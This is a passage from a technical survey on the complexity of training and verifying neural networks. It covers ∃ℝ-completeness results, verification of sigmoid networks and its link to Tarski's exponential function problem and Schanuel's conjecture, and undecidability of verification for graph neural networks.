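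A quadratic condition in the specification doesn't always have the same effect. For a ReLU classifier and Euclidean distance, deciding whether a nearby input changes the class stays in NP, although Wurm's 2024 paper suggests that robustness moves from NP towards ∃ℝ when the distance is no longer linear. Once the activation pattern and the rival class are fixed, the bad inputs form a polyhedron. The point in it closest to the original input solves a system of linear equations, so it has short rational coordinates, and a verifier can compare its squared distance with ε². The difficulty comes from having many products that depend on each other, and a single convex quadratic doesn't create it.

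### Training: the weights are unknown

An instance of the training problem consists of a network architecture, a set of data points with the desired outputs, and an error threshold. The question is whether some choice of weights and biases keeps the total error within the threshold. The inputs are now constants and the weights are unknowns, so a signal that passes through two layers is multiplied by two unknowns. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) observes that with polynomial activations, the output is a polynomial in the weights as well as in the inputs.

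Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, encode ETR-INV in the weights of a network whose activations are all the identity. Their inversion gadget has three inputs s₁, s₂ and s₃, two hidden neurons and the output

x·s₁ + z·(y·s₂ − s₃)

where x, y and z are unknown weights. Two data points are enough to make x and y inverses:

| Input (s₁, s₂, s₃) | Desired output | What it forces |
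|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | yz = 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | x = z |

Similar gadgets provide the weights −x, 1/x and −1/x for each variable. Setting three inputs to 1 adds up the three corresponding weights, so one more data point can express a sum constraint. Some weights in the gadgets must be exactly 1 or −1, which is ensured by extra data points and a rescaling. The rescaling multiplies all weights into a hidden neuron by a non-zero number and divides all weights out of it by the same number, which leaves the function unchanged.

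Training is therefore ∃ℝ-complete even with one hidden layer, three outputs, data of zeros and ones, and an error threshold of 0. But the proof depends on omitting particular connections. If every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer, a network with identity activations and one hidden layer computes an affine map whose matrix has limited rank, and standard regression methods find the one that minimizes squared error.

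*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed this weakness for ReLU networks. The result holds for networks with one fully connected hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs, when the training error must be zero and the data has only 13 different labels (desired output vectors).

A second output introduces products of unknowns that rescaling cannot remove. With a single output, we can rescale each ReLU so that its output weight is 1 or −1, as in the zonotope construction. If we then guess the signs and which ReLUs are on at each data point, the output at every data point is linear in the unknowns, and a linear program decides whether an exact fit exists. With two outputs, each hidden neuron has two output weights, and rescaling can fix only one of them at 1 or −1. The other is still an unknown that multiplies the neuron's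 unknown signal.

The proof represents each variable by the slope of one piece of a piecewise linear function, not by a weight. Data points fix the rest of the function. In two dimensions the pieces become stripes, and a data point where several stripes cross enforces a linear relation between their slopes. The proof gets inverses from the position of a bend. In a simplified example, an output is 0 up to b, then rises with slope s and has to pass through the point (p, 1), so s(p − b) = 1. The network's two outputs get their bends from the same hidden neurons, so moving a bend for one output changes the slope required for the other.

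| One hidden layer | Inputs | Outputs | Training to zero error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, chosen connections | any number | 3 | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Identity, fully connected | any number | any number | polynomial time |
| ReLU, fully connected | 2 | 1 | NP-complete |
| ReLU, fully connected | 2 | 2 | ∃ℝ-complete |
| ReLU, fully connected | 1 | 2 or more | left open by Bertschinger and colleagues |

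Some of these training problems have only irrational solutions. For every algebraic number α (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), Bertschinger and colleagues construct rational data that a network can fit exactly with weights computed from α and rational numbers. No number field that lacks α contains weights that fit the data exactly.

The hard instances need at least about as many data points as hidden neurons. A network with more hidden neurons than data points can fit any data exactly, as long as no input appears with two different labels.

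### Verification when the weights may vary

In a September 2026 paper, Wurm asks whether faulty weights and an allowed input can together produce a bad output. Each weight may vary within an interval, so the question also covers the small errors of analog hardware.

Two identity neurons in a row, with input 1 and weights w₁ and w₂ between 0.9 and 1.1, output w₁w₂. If an output of exactly 1 is bad, then the pairs (10/11, 11/10) and (11/10, 10/11) are both bad. Their midpoint is not, because both weights are 221/220 there and the output is about 1.009. Any linear constraints that allow both pairs also allow their midpoint, so no linear program has exactly the bad pairs as its solutions. If either weight is fixed, the condition becomes linear.

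To encode ETR-INV, the network also has to compare one weight with another. Wurm does this by using one weight in two places, as convolutional networks do. For the constraints x + x = y and xy = 1, the network has three uncertain weights, with p between 0.70 and 0.72 and both r and q between 1.40 and 1.42. Its input is again 1.

| Node | Value | Condition for a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| v | p | 2v = u |
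| u | r | (see the row above) |
| o | q | o = u |
| m | q · v | m = 1 |

The node o makes the value of q visible, so the specification can require q = r. The last condition then means that pr = 1. The only fault that produces a bad output is p = 1/√2 and q = r = √2.

Wurm proves that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete even if every node computes the identity, no weight appears in more than two places, and all intervals are tiny. The interval widths can shrink like 1/Pᶜ, where P is the number of weights and c is any constant. If the weights are fixed, a linear program can verify the same networks. The proof also works for ReLU networks because all its signals are positive, and ReLU leaves positive signals unchanged. For ReLU networks, the safety question is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of complements of ∃ℝ problems.

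This limits how far exact verifiers based on mixed-integer linear programming can be extended. Treating the weights as variables creates products of variables, and Wurm points out that no other encoding of polynomial size can avoid them unless NP = ∃ℝ. Soltanalian's random noise doesn't create such products, because it changes the weights before the verifier starts and they stay constant after that.

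The result for tiny intervals depends on exact equations. Write w₁ = 1 + s and w₂ = 1 + t. Then w₁w₂ = 1 means

s + t + st = 0

If s and t are at most 0.001 in absolute value, the product st is at most a millionth in absolute value, and dropping it leaves a linear equation. Every inversion in Wurm's construction allows the same approximation, so for intervals of width δ, a linear program solves these instances up to an error of about δ². A safety margin larger than that error would make them easy. Tighter tolerances therefore help with the approximate question, though not with the exact one.

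More generally, suppose the inputs and weights are bounded and the verifier may accept outputs within δ of the bad region. For identity and ReLU networks, rounding a real solution to polynomially many digits changes the output by less than δ, so the rounded weights and input can serve as a certificate. This puts the approximate problem in NP, even if δ has polynomially many binary digits.

Wurm leaves open the cases where each weight appears in only one place and where only one weight is uncertain. A short argument puts the second case in NP. Once the activation pattern is fixed, the other conditions are linear inequalities whose coefficients depend on the uncertain weight t. As in the proof that linear programs have short solutions, it is enough to guess which inequalities hold with equality. Cramer's rule then expresses the remaining unknowns as ratios of polynomials in t whose degrees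 are polynomial in the input size. This leaves polynomial inequalities in t alone, and an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether they have a common solution, even if that solution is irrational.

### What this means on real computers

Real computers can't store irrational weights at all. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, study training when the weights must be fractions with polynomially many bits, but the network still computes with exact fractions. The classification changes:

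| Network | Real weights | Weights with polynomially many bits |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | ∃ℝ-complete for ReLU | NP-complete |
| Deep, ReLU | ∃ℝ-hard | NP-complete |
| Deep, non-linear polynomial activation | no result given | #P-hard |

The difference between the last two rows comes from the length of the intermediate numbers. Multiplying by an 8-bit weight adds about 8 bits, while squaring doubles the number of bits. Starting from an 8-bit number, 30 layers of ReLUs with 8-bit weights produce numbers of roughly 250 bits, plus some carries, while 30 squarings produce a number with more than 8 billion bits. Checking a proposed set of weights is therefore easy for ReLU networks, but may not be for polynomial ones.

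Squaring neurons can carry out any sequence of additions and multiplications, and the bits of the result can be hard to predict. A long result isn't always hard to predict, since repeatedly squaring 2 only appends zeros in binary. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that computing a chosen bit of a gradient, which training algorithms follow, is #P-hard for deep polynomial networks. This holds even if every value in the network stays below a constant, because the digits then accumulate after the binary point.

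They also argue that even the sign of a gradient coordinate is hard to compute if a conjecture about polynomials holds and efficient randomised algorithms can't solve all of NP. Hamm and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind the earlier hardness theorem, on which this result builds, are probably too strong, because an idealised machine with exact real arithmetic can find such signs in polynomial time, and their oracle results suggest that such machines can't solve NP-hard problems. The result about single bits doesn't use the theorem's assumptions.

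For verification, exact arithmetic can therefore make even a single test of a deep polynomial network difficult. Rounding removes this difficulty. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that if each activation outputs a number with polynomially many bits, running the network and computing its gradient both take polynomial time. The #P-hardness result for training also requires an unusual loss function, which depends on one particular bit of a very long output. They obtain a weaker result for the standard hinge loss.

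Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that ∃ℝ-completeness explains why people train networks by gradient descent rather than with the solvers that work well on many NP-complete problems. No general solvers of comparable quality exist for ∃ℝ. Known methods can fail even on a modest formula, such as the one expressing that eleven unit squares fit inside a given square. In 2021, the smallest possible side of the outer square was known only to lie between about 3.788 and 3.878. But gradient descent doesn't solve the exact training problem either, since it only searches for a small error. Abrahamsen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether training to within a small distance of the optimum is equally hard.

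Some exact training problems are tractable. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives an algorithm that optimally trains ReLU networks of constant size in which every hidden neuron has at most one outgoing connection. It runs in time polynomial in the amount of data, for any constant number of layers and outputs. The algorithm works because, as in networks with one output, each outgoing weight can be absorbed into the incoming ones, down to the first layer, so no products of unknowns remain.

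Copying each hidden neuron once for every outgoing connection turns any constant-size network into one of this kind without changing its depth. The new network can compute everything the original could and more, so we can't infer from its best fit how well the original could fit the data. For example, in the two-output networks of Bertschinger and colleagues, copying gives each output its own bends and removes the link that enforces xy = 1.

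In a survey of results up to 2023, Brand and colleagues describe the training of arbitrary constant-size ReLU networks as a prominent open question. Benedikt and Mansutti (2026) answer it for exact fitting in *How (and when) can you fit examples to logic-based hypothesis classes*. They prove that if a fixed formula with polynomial equations and inequalities describes a family of functions, deciding whether some member fits the data takes polynomial time in the size of the data. A ReLU network of fixed size has such a formula, with the weights as parameters. In the known algorithms for such formulas, however, the exponent in the running time grows with the number of parameters, so the method is impractical for a network with even a few hundred weights.

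## Sigmoid and tanh networks, and the open problem of the exponential function

Reachability is decidable for networks with polynomial activations, though the algorithms are slow. For networks with the sigmoid activation, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), nobody knows whether an algorithm exists. The question is also open for tanh, because tanh(t) = 2σ(2t) − 1 is just a rescaled and shifted sigmoid. The difficulty comes from the exponential function, and logicians encountered it long before work on verifying neural networks began.

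### Tarski's question

In 1951 Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order, "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". It removes the quantifiers one at a time. For example, it replaces "there is an x with x² + ax + b = 0" with the equivalent condition a² ≥ 4b. Once the quantifiers are gone, only comparisons between known numbers remain.

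Tarski then asked whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements can also contain eˣ. *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) summarises what logicians have learned about this question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Tarski's method doesn't work for these statements, since some formulas with exponentials have no equivalent without quantifiers. But Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula has an equivalent in which all quantifiers are "there exists" and stand at the front. It follows that the numbers x satisfying a formula with one free variable form finitely many points and intervals.

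This finiteness is encouraging, because undecidability proofs often work by defining the whole numbers. The sine function can define them, since sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) recalls that the theory of the reals with the exponential, the sine and the constants π and log 2 is undecidable. A formula that uses only the real exponential can't define the whole numbers, because they don't form finitely many intervals. This rules out the usual way of proving undecidability, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for deciding such formulas.

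### Schanuel's conjecture

We lack a general way to tell whether two expressions with exponentials are exactly equal. For example, feeding the number 1 into two sigmoid neurons in a row gives σ(σ(1)) ≈ 0.675038. The fifth decimal place shows that this isn't 27/40 = 0.675, and with enough digits we could rule out any other fraction that doesn't equal the output. But if the output were a fraction, no number of digits would prove it.

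Stephen Schanuel's conjecture from the 1960s would answer such questions. It concerns any n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a sum of rational multiples of them is 0 only if every multiplier is 0. According to the conjecture, at least n of the 2n numbers made up of these and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except trivial ones like 0 = 0. The case n = 1 is a theorem from the 19th century. It implies that e^q is transcendental for every non-zero rational q, meaning that e^q isn't a root of any non-zero polynomial with integer coefficients.

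Now suppose σ(σ(1)) were a fraction. Then e^σ(1) would also be a fraction, say r, which gives

ln r = σ(1) = e/(1 + e)

Because e is transcendental, ln r is irrational, so 1 and ln r are linearly independent over the rationals. Their exponentials are e and r. Since 1 and r are rational, Schanuel's conjecture implies that e and ln r are algebraically independent. This contradicts the equation above, which relates them algebraically. If the conjecture is true, the network's output is therefore irrational.

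Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the conjecture implies a positive answer to Tarski's question. Berarducci and Gallinaro describe the proof in two steps. If the conjecture holds for real numbers, an algorithm can test whether an equation

p(x₁, …, xₙ, e^x₁, …, e^xₙ) = 0

has a real solution, where p is a polynomial with rational coefficients. And any algorithm for this test yields one for all statements. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture. A counterexample to Schanuel's conjecture therefore wouldn't necessarily make the theory undecidable.

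In 2026, Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a new proof based on axioms. Besides the usual rules for an ordered field, the axioms require that exp(0) = 1, that exp is its own derivative, and that every non-empty bounded set defined by a formula has a least upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, these axioms prove or refute every statement. A program can then decide any statement by listing proofs until it finds one of the statement or its negation.

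The axioms hold for the real numbers even if the conjecture is false, so this program never gives a wrong answer. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the program stops. Listing proofs is impractical for verifying real networks because the search has no useful bound on its running time. In *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel’s Conjecture*, Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues survey other algorithms that depend on the conjecture for termination or correctness.

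Both questions still appear as open in recent papers. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) listed the decidability of the reals with the exponential as a conjecture. In November, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) proved a theorem that assumes Schanuel's conjecture in *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*. This could change quickly. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that dozens of open problems fell within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would make exact verification of sigmoid networks decidable without further work on networks.

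### From a network to a formula

The link from networks to Tarski's question is simple in one direction. Take a network with a single hidden neuron,

h = σ(2x − 1), y = 3h

and ask whether y can reach 2 for some x between 0 and 1. This is the same as asking whether there are numbers x, E and h with

0 ≤ x ≤ 1, E = exp(1 − 2x), h(1 + E) = 1, 3h ≥ 2

A larger network adds one such pair of equations for each neuron. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) used this translation in *Verisig*, a paper on verifying systems with neural controllers, and concluded that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The input and output conditions can be polynomial instead of linear.

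For one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Their idea is to replace each input by its exponential. With z = eˣ, the example becomes

h = z²/(z² + e), 1 ≤ z ≤ e

and the exponential function has disappeared. Only the constant e remains, which comes from the bias and from the upper end of the input range. Tarski's algorithm can't handle this constant directly, so their theorem assumes that the exponentials of all biases are rational, and so are the exponentials of the input bounds after division by a common denominator D of the weights.

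They call these assumptions mild, but networks with rational parameters hardly ever meet them. Since e^q is transcendental for every rational q except 0, all biases and both ends of every input range would have to be 0.

A small change to the proof removes the assumptions. Write t instead of e and ask for which t there is a z with

1 ≤ z ≤ t and 3z² ≥ 2(z² + t)

Tarski's algorithm simplifies this to t ≥ 2. Since e ≈ 2.718, the output can reach 2. In general, if D is now a common denominator of the numbers in the exponents, all the constants are powers of t = e^(1/D). Removing the quantifiers leaves conditions on the signs of polynomials in t with integer coefficients. Because t is transcendental, only the zero polynomial is 0 at t, so computing enough digits of t determines the sign of any other.

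So reachability with linear specifications is decidable for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. The proof doesn't extend to a second hidden layer, because the input to a sigmoid there contains another sigmoid, which leads to numbers like e^σ(1).

### From Tarski's question back to a network

Isac and colleagues proved a converse for networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids, tanh neurons and a rarer activation called NLReLU, which maps t to ln(ReLU(t) + 1). If a procedure could verify every such network, we could use it to decide every statement about the reals with the exponential. The procedure itself would only answer questions of the form "is there an input", while Tarski asked about all combinations of "for all" and "there exists". Networks also can't multiply two signals, only add and scale them.

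Wilkie's theorem seems to take care of the quantifiers, because every statement has an equivalent that uses only "there exists". However, Isac and colleagues know of no method for finding that equivalent. They therefore replace the exponential with the function

exp(1/(1 + x²))

whose exponent always lies between 0 and 1. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that deciding the theory with this tamer function is enough to decide the theory with the full exponential, and that here an algorithm can find the equivalent. (Berarducci and Gallinaro's work suggests another method, for a similar restricted exponential. They prove without any conjecture that their axioms give every formula an equivalent of this kind, so a program can find it by searching through proofs.)

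Products come from logarithms, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b. To get logarithms, the specification runs neurons backwards by fixing what they output. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and require σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then

a = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

and a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = ln x. For x = ½ the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, the logarithm of ½. For x > 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. Negative factors require a case distinction by sign. The tamer function y = exp(1/(1 + x²)) can then be expressed as (1 + x²) · ln y = 1.

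Isac and colleagues say that their proof needs NLReLU, an activation function that hardly any network uses. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that verifying ordinary sigmoid networks is as hard as Tarski's problem. They name a version without NLReLU as a goal for future work.

### Doing without NLReLU

A different encoding gets by with sigmoids and ReLUs. It isn't in the papers above, but it combines their ideas with the inversion constraints from the previous section. Consider three sigmoid neurons in one layer with outputs

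p = σ(a), q = σ(b), r = σ(a + b)

The ratio p/(1 − p) equals eᵃ, so adding the arguments multiplies these ratios. If the specification requires r = 1/7, the ratio for r is 1/6, and

p/(1 − p) · q/(1 − q) = 1/6

which rearranges to

(p + 1/5)(q + 1/5) = 6/25

For example, p = 1/5 and q = 2/5 satisfy both equations. The quantities x = 2(p + 1/5) and y = (25/12)(q + 1/5) are affine functions of the outputs, and their product is 1. Every pair x, y between ½ and 2 with xy = 1 arises in this way.

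Inverses and sums are enough to express products of numbers in a bounded range, as in the hardness proofs for ∃ℝ. Exact reachability is therefore ∃ℝ-hard for a single hidden layer of sigmoids, a case we have just seen is decidable.

Tarski's question also involves numbers outside any bounded range. We can write each of them as a fraction u/v, with u between −1 and 1 and v between 0 and 1, which a sigmoid output always is. The equation x₁ + x₂ = x₃ then becomes

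(u₁v₂ + u₂v₁)v₃ = u₃v₁v₂

and contains only products of bounded numbers. Multiplication and order translate in the same way.

The remaining function is the tamer exponential e^w, whose exponent w = 1/(1 + x²) is also bounded. If x = u/v, then w(u² + v²) = v². The network takes w as an input and sends it to a ReLU neuron, which outputs w unchanged, and a sigmoid neuron, which outputs s = σ(w). Then e^w satisfies e^w(1 − s) = s, where the left side is again a product of bounded numbers.

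A procedure that decides reachability for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids and ReLUs would therefore answer Tarski's question. Conversely, an algorithm for the theory with the exponential would verify all these networks, so either both problems are decidable or neither is. Adding a few ReLUs to the sigmoids turns a problem known to be decidable into one whose decidability is open, because the ReLUs let the output condition use both w and e^w. In a layer of only sigmoids, every input appears only inside an exponential. A specification that compares inputs directly with outputs has the same effect as adding ReLUs, even if all the neurons are sigmoids.

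This encoding doesn't work for deeper networks made only of sigmoids, with separate conditions on inputs and outputs, because a sigmoid can't pass on a value unchanged. Verifying these networks may still be easier than solving Tarski's problem.

### Outputs that touch their bound

It may seem odd that such a question is open, since a computer can calculate a sigmoid to any number of digits. Consider the network

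y = σ(1 + x) + σ(1 − x) − 2σ(1)

for x between −1 and 1, and ask whether y ever reaches 0. The sigmoid curves downwards for positive arguments, so the first two terms add up to 2σ(1) when x = 0 and to less otherwise. The maximum of y is exactly 0.

A numerical verifier would split the interval into small pieces and compute bounds for y on each. The upper bound on the piece around x = 0 is at least 0 however small the piece is, so the verifier can never rule out a violation. Evaluating y at x = 0 doesn't confirm one either, because rounded arithmetic only shows that y is within a tiny distance of 0. If we change the third neuron's bias from 1 to 1 + 10⁻³⁰, the maximum drops to about −4 × 10⁻³¹ and the answer changes from yes to no. The verifier needs more than 30 digits to detect this, and no number of digits is enough to decide the answer with the original bias.

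Tarski's algorithm settles this example because the network has one hidden layer of sigmoids. In deeper networks, the same kind of coincidence can involve numbers like σ(σ(1)), and the only known general method for these cases relies on Schanuel's conjecture.

Such coincidences are rare. Suppose the inputs form a box and the question is whether an output can reach a threshold T. If T is below the maximum, trying more and more inputs eventually finds a violation. If T is above the maximum, dividing the box into finer and finer pieces eventually proves that there is none. The method runs forever only if T equals the maximum. A trained network's maximum is unlikely to equal T exactly, so the open problem has little bearing on whether a particular network can be verified. The encodings of Tarski's question, however, consist of exact equations, so every yes-instance is a coincidence of this kind.

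### Verification with an error margin

The obvious remedy is to accept either answer in borderline cases. As in the result by Bournez and colleagues on narrow smooth networks, for a given positive rational number δ, a verifier must return yes if some output comes within δ of the bad region and no if all outputs stay more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

For the network above, whose maximum is 0, let δ = 0.01 and let the bad region be y ≥ T. The verifier must return yes for T = 0.005 and no for T = 0.03, and it may return either answer for T = 0.015. A yes can be a false alarm, but a no still proves safety, because the verifier must return yes if any output is in the bad region or within δ of it.

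With this margin, the problem is decidable and in NP, because a rounded input can serve as the certificate, as it did for networks with uncertain weights. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 100 sigmoids, one output, and weights between −1 and 1. The slope of the sigmoid is at most ¼, so each hidden layer enlarges a change in its inputs by a factor of at most 100 · ¼ = 25. The output layer enlarges it by at most 100, which gives a total factor of about 10¹⁶. For δ = 0.01, about 70 binary digits per input are enough to keep the rounding error well below δ. The number of digits grows in proportion to the depth and to the number of digits in δ, so the certificate stays short even when δ is exponentially small.

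The verifier then runs the network on this input with slightly more precision and accepts if the output is within 1.5δ of the bad region. This works for every activation function that a computer can approximate in polynomial time and whose slope it can bound. The problem is also NP-hard, even for networks six neurons wide, so the margin lowers the complexity of verifying smooth networks only to that of verifying ReLU networks.

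The margin must be a gap between the two cases. Isac and colleagues describe the tolerant version of "does the maximum reach 0?" as "does the maximum reach −ε?". Taken literally, this is another exact question with a different threshold, and a maximum of exactly −ε causes the same problem that a maximum of exactly 0 did in the original. They cite the 2018 paper by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska for the NP-completeness of the tolerant version, but Sälzer and Lange had already criticised that paper's hardness proof.

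Isac and colleagues also show how to reduce a specification with several conditions to a single output that has to reach 0. If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 must both hold, they add the output

−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b)

which is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. To express that a ≥ 0 must fail, they add an input c between 0 and 1, excluding 0, and require −c − a ≥ 0. The number of extra neurons is proportional to the length of the specification. The construction is exact, but the output for "and" can never be positive, so it touches the bound in every yes-instance. A numerical verifier applied to the new network therefore can't confirm any violation without a margin, even one that was easy to confirm in the original network.

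Ivanov and colleagues arrived at a margin from a different direction. They wanted to verify a controller together with the machine it steers, whose motion follows differential equations, so they turned the network into differential equations as well. For a neuron with argument s, let g(τ) = σ(τs). This function starts at ½ and satisfies

g′ = s · g(1 − g)

and at time τ = 1 it has the value σ(s). Running the equations for one unit of time therefore computes a whole layer. Existing tools for such systems can then enclose all reachable states, and earlier theory guarantees a correct answer once every constraint may be off by some δ.

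Ivanov and colleagues used the method to verify a controller that drives an underpowered car up a hill and another that steers a quadrotor past obstacles. They also compared it with mixed-integer programming, for which they replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise linear approximation. At similar accuracy, mixed-integer programming was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while the running time of the differential-equation method grew linearly.

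## Graph neural networks on graphs of any size

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs. A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule or a power grid, as input and applies the same weights whether the graph has ten nodes or ten million. A verifier therefore has to cover graphs of every size. For many of these networks, no algorithm can do this, even though ReLU is their only activation.

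### One round on three nodes

Every node starts with a label, a vector of numbers that might encode the type of an atom. In each round, every node adds up its neighbours' vectors and feeds the sum and its own vector into a small ReLU network. All nodes use the same network, and the number of rounds is fixed.

A node classifier computes its answer from the final vector of one node. A graph classifier computes its answer from the sum of all nodes' final vectors. Such a sum over all nodes is called a readout. Some networks also compute a readout in every round and pass it to every node.

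Take three nodes in a row, a – b – c, with labels 1, 0 and 1, and let every node compute

new value = ReLU(sum of the neighbours' values − own value)

| Round | a | b | c | Sum over all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the first round, b adds 1 and 1 and subtracts its own 0. After two rounds, the value of a depends on the label of c, which is two steps away. In a larger graph, the value of a after two rounds would not depend on anything more than two steps away.

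If the graph is fixed, we can make one copy of the small network for each node in each round and then connect the copies. The result is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the labels, so reachability is in NP. If the specification limits the number of nodes, there are only finitely many graphs to try.

Without a limit on graph size, a verifier can still check graphs in order of size. It eventually finds a violation if there is one, but it runs forever if the network is safe. To stop in that case too, it would need a computable bound on the size of the smallest violation.

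### From Post's tiles to a graph

Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no such bound exists for graph classifiers. They showed that no algorithm can decide whether a given graph classifier outputs exactly 0 on some graph.

They reduce from Post's correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. An instance is a list of tiles, each with a word on the top and a word on the bottom. The question is whether we can lay tiles in a row, using each as often as we like, so that the top and bottom spell the same word. One of their examples has three tiles:

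| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The order 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution, since both sides spell aabbaaabb. The problem is undecidable because tiles can encode the run of a Turing machine, and no algorithm can compute in advance how long that run will be.

The first step of the reduction turns the tiles into linear constraints on a graph. Some apply at every node and involve its label and the sum of its neighbours' labels. Others apply to the sum of all labels in the graph. A graph satisfies all the constraints only if it encodes a solution.

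Such a graph contains three chains of nodes. The first has a node for each letter of the top word, the second has one for each letter of the bottom word, and the third has one for each tile. Sums are enough to enforce this structure:

- **Numbering.** The first node of a chain has the number 1 and its neighbour has the number 2. After that, twice a node's number must equal the sum of its neighbours' numbers, which forces 3, 4, 5 and so on.
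- **No extra pieces.** A separate ring of nodes that all have the number 5 would also pass, since 2 · 5 = 5 + 5. To exclude it, the number of nodes in a chain must equal the number of its last node.
- **Equal words.** Edges link the two letter chains like the rungs of a ladder. Linked nodes must have the same number and the same letter.
- **Correct tiles.** Each letter node copies the next few letters from the node after it, so a node where a tile starts can check that the tile's word follows. Repeating marks L, M, R along the chain show which neighbour comes next.
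- **Same order.** Each node of the third chain links to the places where its tile starts in the top word and in the bottom word. Both places must name the same tile, and the numbers prevent links from crossing.

The second step turns the constraints into a network. For each constraint t ≤ m, every node computes the penalty clamp(t − m), where clamp, defined in the section on equivalence, cuts its argument off at 0 and 1. The penalty is 0 if t ≤ m and 1 if t ≥ m + 1. The readout sums the penalties over all constraints and nodes. Since penalties are never negative, this sum is 0 exactly when every constraint holds at every node.

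Constraints joined by "or" need more care. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are the penalties for two constraints, f₂ is never more than K, and the first constraint involves only whole numbers, so that f₁ is at least 1 whenever it fails. Then

ReLU(f₂ − K · ReLU(1 − f₁))

is 0 if f₁ = 0 and equals f₂ if f₁ ≥ 1. It is therefore 0 exactly when at least one of the constraints holds. In the constraints that come from tiles, every "or" has a side that involves only whole numbers, and further penalties ensure that the labels on that side really are whole numbers.

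No node in this construction has more than four neighbours, so verifying graph classifiers remains undecidable even if the specification limits every node to four. Sälzer and Lange also show that it is undecidable whether a classifier always has a single top class. They add a second output that is always 0, so the two classes tie exactly when the tiles have a solution.

### Unfolding a graph into a tree

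The same limit on the number of neighbours makes verification decidable for node classifiers. If a network runs for k rounds, a node's final vector depends only on the part of the graph within k steps of that node. Sälzer and Lange therefore unfold this part into a tree.

Take a triangle with nodes u, v and w and a network with two rounds. From v, the network sees two neighbours, u and w, and each of them has one neighbour besides v. It can't detect that these two further nodes are w and u again. It therefore computes the same value for v in the five-node path

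w′ – u – v – w – u′

where w′ and u′ are copies of w and u. If every node has at most four neighbours and the network has three rounds, the tree has at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 nodes. There are finitely many trees of this size. For each one, the algorithm builds the corresponding ordinary ReLU network and solves a reachability question, with linear conditions on the labels and the output.

Unfolding doesn't work for graph classifiers because it changes the number of nodes. The triangle has three nodes and the path has five, so a readout can give them different outputs.

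The limit on neighbours is also easily undermined if the specification can require a node joined to all others, because this hub can add up values from the whole graph. Sälzer and Lange point out that verifying node classifiers then becomes undecidable too.

Most research on the robustness of graph neural networks studies decidable cases. It typically starts from one given graph and allows an attacker to add or delete a limited number of nodes or edges. Only finitely many graph structures are then possible, so verification is decidable even for graph classifiers.

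### Networks as counting formulas

One can also keep the number of neighbours unlimited and restrict the activation function. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, study networks on graphs whose nodes start with yes-or-no labels, called colours. Edges can have a direction, and the network can separately add up the vectors of a node's out-neighbours (which the node's edges point to) and its in-neighbours (whose edges point to the node). The network accepts a node if the first entry of the node's final vector is at least ½. Satisfiability is the question of whether the network accepts some node of some graph.

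The simplest restricted activation is the truncated ReLU, the function clamp used above. It is an example of an eventually constant activation, which takes one fixed value below some threshold and another above a second threshold.

With these activations and rational weights, a node can take only finitely many values, however large the graph is. For example, if a neuron computes clamp(r/3), where r is the number of red neighbours, its value is 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. In the next layer, every weighted sum of such values is a multiple of some fixed fraction, and only finitely many multiples of that fraction lie between 0 and 1. The argument fails for irrational weights, because √2·r − b takes infinitely many values between 0 and 1 for whole numbers r and b.

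Because there are finitely many values, a sum over neighbours depends only on how many neighbours have each value. In the example, it is

⅓ · (neighbours with value ⅓) + ⅔ · (neighbours with value ⅔) + (neighbours with value 1)

A condition on the sum is therefore a linear inequality between counts. Benedikt and colleagues translate the whole network into a formula built from such inequalities, which can be nested and joined with "and", "or" and "not". For example, one such formula is true of a node when it has more red neighbours than blue ones.

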